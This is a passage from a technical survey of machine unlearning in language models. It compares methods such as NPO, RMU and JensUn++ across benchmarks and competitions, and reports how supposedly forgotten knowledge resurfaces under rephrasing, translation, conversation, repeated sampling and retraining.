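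In the same tests, training every layer gave a task score of 0.587 and reduced MMLU to 0.391. Training only the feed-forward weights of the first six layers gave nearly the same task score, 0.572, and kept MMLU at 0.477. Restricting the update therefore preserved a good deal of competence, though success on the task was modest. When Agrawal and Huang also trained the attention weights, the task score rose by 0.2, but most of the MMLU advantage disappeared.

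Ramakrishna and colleagues conclude that most systems struggled to remove the unwanted material completely while staying useful. MMLU scores fell into two clusters, one on each side of the 0.371 cut-off, with most entries above it. The organisers suspect that teams deliberately tuned their programs to stop before scores fell that far. The typical loss in the competition may therefore reflect the choice of cut-off as much as the loss that forgetting makes unavoidable.

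### Results at 1 billion parameters

AILS-NTUA also won at 1 billion parameters, with a final score of 0.688, followed by Agrawal and Huang with 0.652. Their task scores were 0.964 and 0.973. A model of this size can therefore stop producing the forget set and still reproduce most of the retain set. The entry that combined NPO with small LoRA matrices came third with 0.586. A bug had cut short its run on the larger model.

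MMLU can't measure how much general competence was lost in this forgetting, because accuracy was already close to chance. Agrawal and Huang report a fall from 0.27 to 0.24 and describe it as keeping 88 per cent of the original accuracy. Random guessing on MMLU's four-option questions would score about 0.25, which is more than 90 per cent of the original.

### The baselines and the course of the damage

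The organisers ran the four baselines for ten passes over the data with a single learning rate and no tuning. On the 7-billion-parameter model, gradient ascent reduced both sets of scores to zero and MMLU nearly to chance. A model in that state still gets a final score of 0.394, higher than the fourth-placed team's, because membership inference can no longer identify the forget set. Only NPO would have met the MMLU condition, and it failed on both the task and membership inference.

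Gradient difference had a task score of zero as a baseline and 0.827 in the winning entry. The winners used essentially the same loss function but applied it with LoRA, a different mix of data and repeated small portions of the forget set. This gap is larger than most gaps between rival loss functions, which is a reason for caution when a paper reports that its new loss beats an untuned baseline.

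In their LUME paper, Ramakrishna and colleagues plot the 7-billion-parameter model's scores after each pass. With gradient difference, one of the baselines, the retain scores first collapsed along with the forget scores, then began to rise again as training on the retain set took effect. Meanwhile the forget set kept becoming less probable, and after the seventh pass the membership-inference AUC dropped below 0.5.

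Xu and colleagues saw a similar turn in one of their two models before merging. For most of the first pass, the scores on the forget and retain sets fell together. After about 165 steps, the model began to recover its knowledge of the retain set. The overall weight changes before and after this point were at an angle of 70 to 85 degrees, so the later training moved the weights in a largely different direction. Stopping early, the usual remedy for gradient ascent, could leave a model trained with a retain term at its worst point.

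### Eight methods at 1 billion parameters

The competition teams tuned their own methods with unequal effort. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna and colleagues gave each of eight methods 27 trial settings. They again used Llama-3.2-1B and TOFU's 10 per cent task, and scored each result on three criteria.

The forgetting score combines four measures of memorisation, inverted so that a higher score means less remaining knowledge. The privacy score measures how closely membership inference on the unlearned model matches the result on the retrained reference. The utility score combines TOFU's own utility measure with a check for gibberish in answers about the forgotten authors, relative to the model before unlearning. The last two columns give harmonic means.

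| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Refusal training | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
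| Refusal by preference training | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

UNDIAL trains the model to match its own predictions, but with the token to be forgotten made less likely. AltPO trains the model to prefer made-up answers, which it generates itself, over the original ones.

With all three scores included, SimNPO ranks first and gradient difference last. Without privacy, gradient difference ranks first and SimNPO sixth. The order changes because gradient difference has a forgetting score of 0.97, far above the retrained reference's 0.31 (first row), and only the privacy score penalises the excess. The harmonic mean of the retrained model's forgetting and utility scores is 0.47 (the published table repeats 0.58, the figure that includes privacy). Without privacy, six of the eight methods would therefore score higher than the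 retrained model, which represents perfect unlearning.

The ranking also depends on how Dorna and colleagues chose among the 27 settings. They picked the one with the best combination of forgetting and utility, and left out the privacy score because a developer can't compute it without a retrained model. For gradient difference, this favours settings that forget too much and then score badly on privacy, so the method might have ranked higher with a milder setting.

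Five of the methods kept at least 93 per cent of the model's utility, but this figure is hardly comparable with the much larger losses in the competition. TOFU measures utility with short factual questions, many of them about authors in the retain set, and most of these methods continue to train the model on that set.

### Moving along the trade-off

The weight $\lambda$ on the retain term most directly controls the trade-off between forgetting and competence. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) varied $\lambda$ in three models: Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion parameters), Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (3 billion) and Gemma-3-12B (12 billion, above the range of small models).

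Their method, partial model collapse, exploits a known fault of language models. A model that trains repeatedly on its own output gradually loses variety, until it gives only a few answers. Scholten and colleagues bring this about for the forget questions alone. The model generates several answers to each question, the software keeps the one that least resembles the model's original answer, and the model trains on that. The loss is

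$$\lambda\,\ell_r + \ell_f,$$

where $\ell_r$ is the ordinary training loss on retain-set answers and $\ell_f$ is the same loss on the selected answers. The method never trains on the true answers to the forget questions.

On TOFU's 10 per cent task, a larger $\lambda$, which gives the retain term more weight, generally led to higher utility and weaker forgetting in all three models. This is because more of each update goes into preserving the wanted answers and less into replacing the unwanted ones. No value of $\lambda$ removed this trade-off. Scholten and colleagues also tried 100 settings for each competing method and found that partial model collapse reached combinations of forgetting and utility that the others did not.

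Part of this advantage may come from using ROUGE-L to score forgetting. The 3-billion-parameter model typically learned to end its reply to a forget question immediately, and an empty reply gets the highest possible forgetting score.

During training, utility dropped sharply in the pass where the answers to the forget questions collapsed, then quickly recovered. With ten sampled answers per question, Phi-1.5 reached this collapse only in the eighth pass. Scholten and colleagues also found that gradient checkpointing, a memory-saving technique that should leave the results unchanged, produced entirely different training paths from the same settings and random seeds. Small differences between two unlearned models may therefore mean very little.

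They also tested broader competence on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy and a harder version. The table gives the original model's accuracy and its accuracy after unlearning, both in per cent.

| Model | MMLU | ARC, easy | ARC, harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion) | 41.7 → 40.6 | 76.2 → 68.9 | 44.6 → 42.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 60.4 → 59.2 | 73.8 → 72.3 | 43.7 → 43.4 |
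| Gemma-3-12B | 71.5 → 69.3 | 83.5 → 84.2 | 60.8 → 60.3 |

The "before" figures are for the models as their developers released them, so the losses include any damage from fine-tuning on TOFU. Most of the losses are small. Phi-1.5 lost the most on the easy ARC questions and Gemma lost the most on MMLU, so the table gives no clear evidence that larger models lose less.

NPO can also make the words of a forgotten fact less likely in unrelated text, which multiple-choice scores can miss. If the fact is that someone is a carpenter, the word "carpenter" can become less likely even in text that has nothing to do with that person. Scholten and colleagues, who ran NPO only on the two smaller models, measured the probability of forget-set words in unrelated Wikipedia text. After NPO, the average probability was 0.12 lower than in a model trained only on the retain set, and some words went from nearly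 certain to nearly impossible. Partial model collapse caused no systematic shift.

### Whether larger models pay less

Di Gennaro and colleagues studied size most directly, with four models from the Qwen2.5 family that have 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on TOFU and then applied MASC or SimNPO. After fine-tuning, they measured ROUGE-L on the original questions, as a sign of verbatim memorisation, and on paraphrased questions. To each set of scores they fitted a power law,

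$$s(N) = C N^{a},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. The exponent $a$ was 0.269 for the original questions and 0.111 for the paraphrases. From the smallest model to the largest, a 14-fold increase in size, the first score therefore roughly doubles and the second rises by about a third. Larger models seem to gain more in reproducing a text than in answering new questions about it.

The fit uses four model sizes, and scores on the original questions were already near the maximum of 1 at 7 billion parameters. Larger models also scored higher on these questions before fine-tuning on the fictitious authors, with a ROUGE-L of 0.20 at 0.5 billion parameters and 0.43 at 7 billion. This earlier advantage may explain some of the trend after fine-tuning.

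After unlearning, however, both methods gave forgetting scores in a similar range at all four sizes, and larger models had higher utility. For MASC, the similar forgetting scores are partly due to its stopping rule, which ends each run once the same share of forget-set tokens has become improbable enough. SimNPO has no such rule, so its result is more informative. The utility result is harder to interpret, since Di Gennaro and colleagues compare the models' utility after unlearning, and a larger model may have more left only because it started with more.

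Neither size showed a clear advantage in the competition. Of the four teams with published scores at both sizes, three had a higher task score at 1 billion parameters and one at 7 billion. The winner's task score was 0.964 on the smaller model and 0.827 on the larger. Each team could submit up to five programs, so a team's two scores may come from different programs.

The LUME baselines suggest why such comparisons disagree. With the same learning rate and number of passes, the 7-billion-parameter model forgot too much and the 1-billion-parameter model too little. If researchers use the same settings for every size, a difference between sizes may show only that one model has forgotten more and lost more of its other abilities as a result, even if both face the same trade-off.

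Results from vision-language models, which take images as well as text, fit this explanation in part. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models from several families on photographs and personal records of 60 invented people, then tried to make the models forget five of those people. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly for one method, which changes only selected weights in the language part of the model. The middle columns cover questions that ask for a forgotten person's identity or require combining clues about that person.

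| Model | Forgotten people: attributes | Forgotten people: identity | Forgotten people: combined clues | Retained people: attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion | 40.0 | 40.9 | 46.7 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | 44.8 | 49.1 | 75.6 | 93.7 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 14.3 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 64.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion | 42.4 | 11.8 | 13.3 | 94.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion | 42.4 | 21.8 | 31.1 | 94.6 |

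In the Qwen3-VL family, the 8-billion-parameter model forgot the most and also lost the most about the people it should have remembered. The gap between retained and forgotten attributes is about 49 points at 4 billion parameters and 50 at 8 billion, so the larger model seems to have forgotten more overall without becoming more selective.

The LLaVA models are harder to explain in this way. Both kept about 94.5 per cent of the retained attributes and the same share of the forgotten ones, but the 13-billion-parameter model still identified forgotten people almost twice as often as the 7-billion-parameter model, and did more than twice as well on combined clues. Plain gradient ascent, by contrast, barely affected the smaller model, while the larger one fell to 54.8 per cent on forgotten attributes and 66.5 per cent on retained ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that size changes the trade-off,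 but that neither the direction nor the amount of that change carries over from one model family to another.

Comparing models of different sizes also assumes that each model had learned the facts before it was made to forget them. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, found that this assumption often fails in vision-language benchmarks. LLaVA-1.5-7B, fine-tuned on two earlier benchmarks, had learned few of the names and personal details it was later supposed to forget. In the paper's experiments, memorisation improved greatly as the number of training questions about a person rose above 20, and it was best when 70 per cent of the questions named the person.

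Sun and colleagues' models had also learned unevenly. When asked before unlearning whether two records belonged to the same person, the Qwen3-VL models correctly answered yes 42.5 per cent of the time at 2 billion parameters, 100 per cent at 4 billion and 65 per cent at 8 billion. All three started at 98.6 per cent on direct questions about attributes, so those questions allow a safer comparison between sizes.

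## Whether forgetting covers rephrased questions and spares related facts

A model that has forgotten a fact should not give it in response to any question, however worded, but should keep everything else it knows, which is too much to list. Peleg and colleagues call this an asymmetric generalisation problem, because training can cover only a sample of the questions about the target fact and about everything else. A model under-forgets if it still gives the fact when asked in a way the training did not cover, and over-forgets if it also loses facts that merely resemble the target.

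Their benchmark, SUITE (Selective Unlearning of Isolated Topics and Events), measures both failures on real subjects that models learned about in pretraining. One subject is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986. A direct question names the subject: "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?" A reverse question supplies the detail and asks for the subject: "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?" An indirect question leaves out the name and asks how far into the flight the disaster of January 1986 happened, so the model must first work out which disaster that was. After unlearning, the model should fail all three questions but still know that Challenger first flew in 1983.

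Each topic has 25 facts, and each fact is tested with three types of question in 15 wordings each. A second language model grades the answers, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of its 45 prompts brings it out. The score for knowledge the model should keep is a plain average. The retain questions range from other facts about the shuttle, through similar spacecraft and accidents, to distant subjects. Some have the same form as a forget question, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. Others share only a word with the topic, such as a question about the depth of the Challenger Deep in the Pacific.

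The rule for forgetting is strict enough to penalise lucky guesses. Suppose a model has no information about a fact but guesses it correctly 2 per cent of the time. If the guesses were independent, it would get at least one of 45 prompts right about 60 per cent of the time. A model that refuses to answer avoids this risk, so the rule favours refusals over the plausible wrong answers that a retrained reference would often give.

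### Narrow and broad training data

To test how much the training questions matter, Peleg and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (3 billion parameters) on two question sets about the Challenger disaster. The narrow set, modeled on an earlier benchmark, has only direct questions about the disaster, and its retain questions cover only related subjects such as other space missions. The broad set, which is SUITE's own, adds reverse questions about the disaster. Its retain questions also cover the shuttle's other flights and general knowledge, and some have the same form as the disaster questions or share a word with them. Neither set includes indirect questions.

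The table shows the percentage of target facts that each model still revealed, both for direct questions alone and in the worst case over all question types, and the percentage of retain questions it answered correctly.

| Method | Narrow: direct | Narrow: worst case | Narrow: retained | Broad: direct | Broad: worst case | Broad: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92 | 100 | 51.1 | 92 | 100 | 51.1 |
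| Gradient difference | 0 | 16 | 23.8 | 4 | 4 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 16 | 96 | 40.8 | 8 | 12 | 39.8 |
| PDU | 12 | 92 | 39.5 | 12 | 36 | 46.8 |
| RMU | 4 | 100 | 46.9 | 8 | 100 | 49.8 |
| JensUn | 0 | 12 | 45.7 | 0 | 0 | 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 4 | 47.1 | 0 | 0 | 50.5 |

PDU treats forgetting as an optimisation problem with a constraint on how much the model may lose elsewhere. JensUn is the predecessor of JensUn++.

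After narrow training, the RMU model revealed 1 of the 25 facts when asked directly and all 25 in the worst case. The NPO model revealed 4 when asked directly and 24 in the worst case. A developer who tested only direct questions would have concluded that both methods had largely worked.

RMU probably fails on the reverse and indirect questions because they do not contain "Challenger", the one capitalised word the model had apparently learned to react to. Peleg and colleagues gave the narrowly trained models ten harmless questions containing the word, including one about which carmaker produces the Challenger. The RMU model produced gibberish for all ten. When they wrote "challenger" without the capital, it gave readable answers, though often wrong ones.

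Narrow training also damaged what the models knew about the shuttle itself. The original model answered 44 per cent of the questions about Challenger's other history. NPO reduced this to 16 per cent, PDU to 12, and all the other methods, including JensUn++, to zero. When asked for the year of the first flight, the NPO model gave 1981 and a claim that the shuttle was named after a children's novel. The PDU model's answer was that the shuttle had not existed, and the JensUn++ model generated a refusal. Yet general-knowledge scores stayed within 2 points of the original 86 for every method except gradient difference, so a broad test would have shown almost none of this damage.

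Broad training reduced the worst-case figure for every method except RMU. NPO's fell from 96 to 12 per cent, and gradient difference also recovered most of the knowledge it should have kept. Some improvement was to be expected because both the broad training set and the test contain reverse questions. Indirect questions are a fairer check because they were new to every model. On direct and indirect questions together, NPO's figure fell from 28 to 12 per cent, but its retained knowledge did not improve. Peleg and colleagues also chose settings separately for the two training sets, so the models differed in more than their training data.

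Stronger training did not help RMU either. At the highest learning rate that Peleg and colleagues tried with the broad set, the model still revealed 76 per cent of the facts, and its MMLU score fell to 23.5, slightly below chance.

### Four topics in a row

In a harder test, the same 3-billion-parameter model had to forget four topics one after another: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. The next table shows the results after the last topic, averaged over all four. The final column covers the facts closest to each topic, such as Challenger's earlier flights.

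| Method | Target facts revealed, worst case | Gibberish answers to forget questions | MMLU | All retain questions | Closest facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95 | 0.4 | 58.0 | 53.2 | 44.0 |
| Gradient difference | 38 | 84.1 | 57.2 | 47.4 | 17.3 |
| NPO | 29 | 25.3 | 58.2 | 43.3 | 24.0 |
| PDU | 33 | 79.6 | 58.5 | 51.8 | 30.7 |
| JensUn | 14 | 77.2 | 58.9 | 50.0 | 25.3 |
| JensUn++ | 3 | 0.0 | 57.8 | 51.6 | 38.7 |

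JensUn++ reduced worst-case knowledge from 95 to 3 per cent, and the three remaining facts all came from the last topic. MMLU scores hardly changed for any method. Scores on the most closely related facts differed much more between methods, ranging from 17.3 to 38.7. JensUn++ lost the least on these facts, falling from 44.0 to 38.7. However, only three topics have such questions, with 25 each, so the drop is four questions out of 75.

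Results on Ministral-3-3B, another 3-billion-parameter model, were similar but less favourable. JensUn++ reduced worst-case knowledge from 88 to 3 per cent, but MMLU fell from 65.3 to 64.5 and the score on the closest facts fell from 38.7 to 29.3. Peleg and colleagues also added kinds of prompts not used in training or tuning, such as role-play and questions in French and Spanish. These raised the worst-case figure by at most 2 points for any method.

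One group built the benchmark, the training data and the winning method. It also chose every method's settings on the Challenger topic, whose score is included in the average. The group tuned the competing methods similarly and trained them on the same data, but JensUn++ trains the model to refuse, and refusals score well under the worst-case rule. A test by another group with its own questions would be stronger evidence.

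A low training loss does not prove that a model has forgotten what it was trained to forget. JensUn++ normally trains the model to refuse even partway through the right answer. When Peleg and colleagues omitted this training and tested the model on the Challenger topic alone, it revealed 48 per cent of the facts in the worst case, although its training loss had fallen almost to zero.

The gibberish column matters because most forgetting scores count gibberish as success. A retrained reference model would reply in ordinary sentences, so gibberish does not meet the formal goal. It also makes the model useless on the subject and may alert users that someone has tampered with it. Invented answers can be worse. For example, a model trained with gradient difference invented accusations against a real singer. NPO produced less gibberish than most methods, but its model named two wrong people when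 asked who had advised Steve Jobs on his cancer treatment.

A model retrained without the forgotten data would also give some wrong answers, so a mistaken date need not count as a failure of unlearning. Peleg and colleagues consider it ethically and legally unacceptable to leave the output uncontrolled, because the model might then produce a harmful fabrication. They used a language model to identify gibberish and checked its judgments against those of 14 people, which differed on 4 of 278 answers.

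### Questions that take several steps

Indirect questions also expose knowledge in larger models. In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (8 billion parameters), with well-known people as the targets. Before unlearning, they repeatedly asked the model about each person and related things, and arranged its answers as a network of facts. They then generated questions by following paths through the network. For Stephen King, a one-step question asks who wrote *The Shining*. A two-step question asks who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance, so the model has to identify the book first.

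Averaged over the 12 methods, the unlearned models still correctly answered 20.1 per cent of one-step questions, 27.0 per cent of two-step questions and 33.9 per cent of three-step questions. The original model was less accurate on three-step questions (84.1 per cent) than on one-step questions (98.6 per cent). The unlearned models therefore kept about a fifth of the original accuracy on one-step questions and about two fifths on three-step questions. Replacing the intermediate name with an alias raised accuracy on two-step questions by another 2.4 percentage points.

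Shah and colleagues suggest that one-step and two-step questions take different routes through the network's layers. In the original model, the answer to a one-step question mostly emerged in the middle layers. For a two-step question, the model identified the book in layers 1 to 11 and the author in layers 12 to 32. Unlearning on direct questions might disrupt the first route and leave the second intact. This explanation is tentative because the measurements show where the original model finds an answer, not what unlearning changed.

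The same models lost more knowledge near the target than further away. On average, they answered 61.7 per cent of questions about facts one step from the forgotten ones and 67.7 per cent about facts two steps away, compared with at least 98 per cent originally. This agrees with the SUITE results on the shuttle's other flights. Peleg and colleagues object, however, that a network built by the model itself does not reliably separate what to forget from what to keep. Some of the lost neighbouring facts may be ones the model should have forgotten.

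Adding steps to a question can increase or reduce leakage, depending on the unlearning method. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared direct questions with six kinds of multi-step question, also on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. NPO cut accuracy on direct questions by 71.9 per cent of its original level, compared with 60.6 per cent for simple chains of facts and 31.4 per cent for questions that require ruling out alternatives. RMU cut accuracy by 22.0 per cent on direct questions and 81.3 per cent on questions that require ruling out alternatives. A large cut on a difficult kind of question is weaker evidence of forgetting than the same cut on a direct question, because it may also mean that the model has become worse at reasoning.

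A model may leak a fact without having kept the fact itself. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* argues that a supposedly forgotten fact can persist through correlated facts from which the model, or its user, can infer it. For instance, a model that retains someone's country of citizenship can infer the continent. Whether this counts as failure depends on the goal. The formal definition allows it, because a retrained reference model could make the same inference. A developer who wants to prevent the inference would also have to remove some of the supporting facts, which may be harmless in themselves.

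### The same question in another language

Translating a question tests whether forgetting extends beyond its original wording. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, translated TOFU's questions about invented authors into four other languages and used the UNLEARN method to make a Llama 3 model forget a tenth of the authors. After unlearning in English, the model passed TOFU's statistical test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi written in its own script. Unlearning in Hindi worked in Hindi but did not reliably carry over to the other languages.

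Poor translation is an unlikely explanation, since bilingual reviewers approved 96.5 per cent of a sample of the Hindi questions. Lizzo and Heck found that the changes needed to remove the facts overlapped heavily between languages but also had a part specific to each. Removing the shared part caused forgetting in all the languages, while removing a language-specific part mainly affected that language. The main results suggest that the French and Spanish prompts in the SUITE experiment were a fairly easy test, but they come from a single method and invented facts, so facts from pretraining may behave differently.

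### Ordinary conversation

All the tests so far judge a single reply. Pan and Wang continue the conversation with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B models that have undergone unlearning on WMDP's biosecurity questions. In one version, the user tells the model when its answer is wrong and asks it to try again. A second also removes the rejected option from the list. In a third, the user asks the model to reconsider without saying whether the answer was right.

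The table gives accuracy in per cent. Guessing scores 25 per cent, both on the first answer and after a neutral request to reconsider. If the user says an answer is wrong only when it is, guessing can reach 50 per cent, because a quarter of the first guesses are right and a second guess has a one-in-three chance of being right on the rest.

| Model | First answer | Told it was wrong | Wrong option removed | Asked to reconsider |
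|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 66.9 | 83.0 | 83.1 | 65.5 |
| Llama, gradient ascent | 25.0 | 59.2 | 75.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama, NPO | 24.9 | 69.7 | 70.2 | 47.8 |
| Llama, RMU | 26.9 | 31.9 | 53.8 | 26.8 |
| Zephyr, original | 62.8 | 81.5 | 81.9 | 55.3 |
| Zephyr, gradient ascent | 24.9 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 28.9 |
| Zephyr, NPO | 24.7 | 54.3 | 69.2 | 25.1 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 32.1 | 39.8 | 55.8 | 29.2 |

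Asking the model to reconsider is the most telling condition because it gives the model no information about the answer. It nearly doubled the accuracy of the Llama model trained with NPO but had no real effect on the Zephyr model trained the same way. With the wrong option removed, the models trained with gradient ascent and NPO scored around 70 per cent or more, well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They must have kept much of the knowledge that seemed to be missing from their first answers.

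The forgetting in these models was not selective, though. Before any conversation, the Llama model's MMLU score had already fallen from 57.4 to 24.8 with gradient ascent and to 27.7 with NPO, so it had lost most of its ability to answer multiple-choice questions on any subject. Training might have made it favour one option letter, and removing that letter would then expose the knowledge it retained. The experiment therefore shows that a model can score near chance and still retain knowledge, but not that conversation reverses well-targeted forgetting.

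RMU kept the MMLU score at 55.2 and gave steadier answers under questioning. But the Llama model changed only 17.6 per cent of its wrong answers when told they were wrong, so Pan and Wang suspect that the steadiness reflects rigidity more than forgetting. Higher learning rates made the gradient-ascent and NPO models similarly rigid.

Earlier conversation on other subjects had a smaller effect. When a simulated user first discussed sociology questions with the Llama model trained with NPO and a KL term, accuracy on the biosecurity questions rose from 25.8 to 33.4 per cent. Sociology cannot supply facts about biosecurity, so the model must have had them already. With RMU, conversation exposed over-forgetting instead. After a few questions about biosecurity, the Llama model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 55.2 to 23.0.

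### Asking the same question many times

Most evaluations always pick the likeliest token, so a repeated question gets the same answer. Deployed systems usually sample tokens at random, so asking again can produce a different one. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure the effect by scoring $k$ sampled answers and keeping the most revealing one:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\Bigr],$$

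where $S_j$ is the score of the $j$-th answer, from 0 for no leak to 1 for the full fact. If each answer has an independent 2 per cent chance of revealing the fact, the measure is 0.02 for one answer and about 0.92 for 128.

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (1 billion parameters) on TOFU's 10 per cent task, with a second model judging whether each answer implied the correct one. After NPO, leakage rose from 0.206 with one sample to 0.745 with 128. Leakage also rose from 0.169 to 0.622 for the retrained reference model, which was never trained on the authors to be forgotten, so many of TOFU's answers are evidently easy to guess in 128 attempts.

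With one sample, the original model scored 0.288, and NPO closed 69 per cent of the gap between that score and the retrained model's. With 128 samples, the original model scored 0.886, and NPO closed only 53 per cent of the gap. Repeated sampling therefore reveals knowledge that a single answer misses, but much less than the raw score suggests.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a remedy, RULE, which repeatedly samples answers during training and adds any that leak to the forget set. With gradient difference as the underlying method, RULE kept leakage at 0.041 even with 128 samples, far below the retrained reference's 0.622, and did not reduce the score on retained authors. RULE may suit a developer who wants the answer never to appear, but a model that had never seen the forgotten authors would guess right much more often.

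Llama-2-7B's leakage on the MUSE news articles rose from 0.23 to 0.94 after NPO. The score is ROUGE-L recall, which does not fall when an answer includes irrelevant text. Guessing may explain part of the increase. When asked for the new number of a Polish bus route, the retrained reference also gave the right number at least once in 64 attempts. The sampling settings affect leakage too. On TOFU, repeated attempts revealed hardly anything more when the software sampled only from the few most likely tokens, which together held 20 per cent of the probability.

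Reisizadeh and colleagues repeatedly sampled Zephyr-7B's answers to WMDP's biosecurity questions. After unlearning with RMU, the model leaked more as they drew more answers, but after NPO it leaked nothing, however many they drew. The NPO model's written answers were gibberish, and when they added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth multiple-choice option, the model chose it more than 90 per cent of the time.

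## Whether the knowledge is removed or only hidden

A model that answers wrongly, refuses or writes gibberish may have lost the fact or may still hold it. If another question reliably brings the fact out, the weights still encode it, but failed questions can't show that the fact is gone, because a different wording might have worked.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, found that a small change in a question's wording can bring back an answer that a model stopped giving after unlearning. To see which words an answer depended on, they removed the question's words one at a time and measured how much less likely the answer became. For questions about the MUSE news articles, models that still answered correctly after unlearning relied on the same words as before in 69.6 per cent of cases, compared with 35.4 per cent for models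 that now failed. Adding a short phrase that drew attention to those words brought back many of the missing answers in models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, without changing the weights further. The phrase repeated words from the question, so it could not supply the answer, but trying several phrases per question gave the models extra chances to guess.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

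Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a definition of removal. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, treated as a random variable, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U$ the unlearning process. The process has fully removed the fact if and only if

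$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. In other words, if the true year had been 1949, the unlearned weights would have been no different, apart from the randomness of training. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could realistically guess from the rest of the training data. It also rules out a model that consistently avoids the right answer.

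Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, because that would mean training many models on data with different answers. But a successful test sets a minimum. If both years are equally likely beforehand and an examiner can recover the right one from the weights with probability $p$, then

$$I(U(\theta);Y) \ge 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.9$, the weights must hold at least 0.53 of the one bit needed to specify the year. At $p = 0.5$, the minimum is zero, but the weights could still hold the year, since a better examiner might have found it.

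The examiner may process the weights in any way that doesn't bring in outside information about $Y$, because processing alone cannot add any. Many earlier tests broke this condition by retraining a model on some of the forgotten facts and measuring how quickly its accuracy returned. Such training can teach the facts again, and Deeb and Roger point out that no number of training steps separates recovering a fact from teaching it.

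They avoid the problem by unlearning a set of independent facts, splitting it at random into two parts, $T$ and $V$, then retraining the model on $T$ and testing it on $V$. $T$ might include the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain, and $V$ the year Pac-Man was released. The first date doesn't help the model work out the second, so if retraining on $T$ restores the answers in $V$, the weights must have held them all along. Retraining can have this effect because the same unlearning process hid both parts, so a model that starts answering questions about $T$ again may also start answering those about $V$.

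Deeb and Roger used four sets of facts:

- the years of major events in the twentieth century;
- MMLU questions, grouped into categories that have little in common;
- 785 WMDP questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity, selected from 3,260 to exclude questions that overlap or test a skill;
- invented years of birth for randomly generated names, which the model first had to learn by fine-tuning.

Each test used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for the examination. The unlearning used plain sentences, while the retraining and the examination used four-option multiple-choice questions.

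Because the birthdays were invented, Deeb and Roger could run a control with a model that had never learned them. They retrained it on $T$ and tested it on $V$. Its best score was 31.2 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and picking the best of several results tends to raise the score. The birthdays in $T$ therefore reveal little or nothing about those in $V$. This control isn't possible for facts from pretraining, because the model has already seen them. For those facts, the independence of $T$ and $V$ depends on how carefully the researchers chose the questions.

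The main experiments used Llama 3 8B (8 billion parameters) and three methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers. Deeb and Roger set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5 per cent. They summarise the outcome as

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}.$$

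For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every method. This rate includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 80 per cent, a model with no knowledge would still have a recovery rate of 31 per cent, and a rate of 88 per cent would mean that the model had regained about 83 per cent of the original's margin over guessing. Even after correcting for guessing, most of the knowledge was still there.

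The result also holds when RMU is too strong to preserve general competence. Deeb and Roger applied it to the historical dates so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 per cent, and retraining still restored much of the accuracy on the forgotten dates. They also tested the version of Zephyr-7B that WMDP's creators had released after applying RMU, and recovered most of the accuracy it had lost.

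RMU again had a high recovery rate on the invented birthdays, but this time gradient difference and training on incorrect answers had rates below 35 per cent. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, guessing alone would give a rate of about 25 per cent, so these two methods left little knowledge that the test could detect. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and that such changes are easier to reverse.

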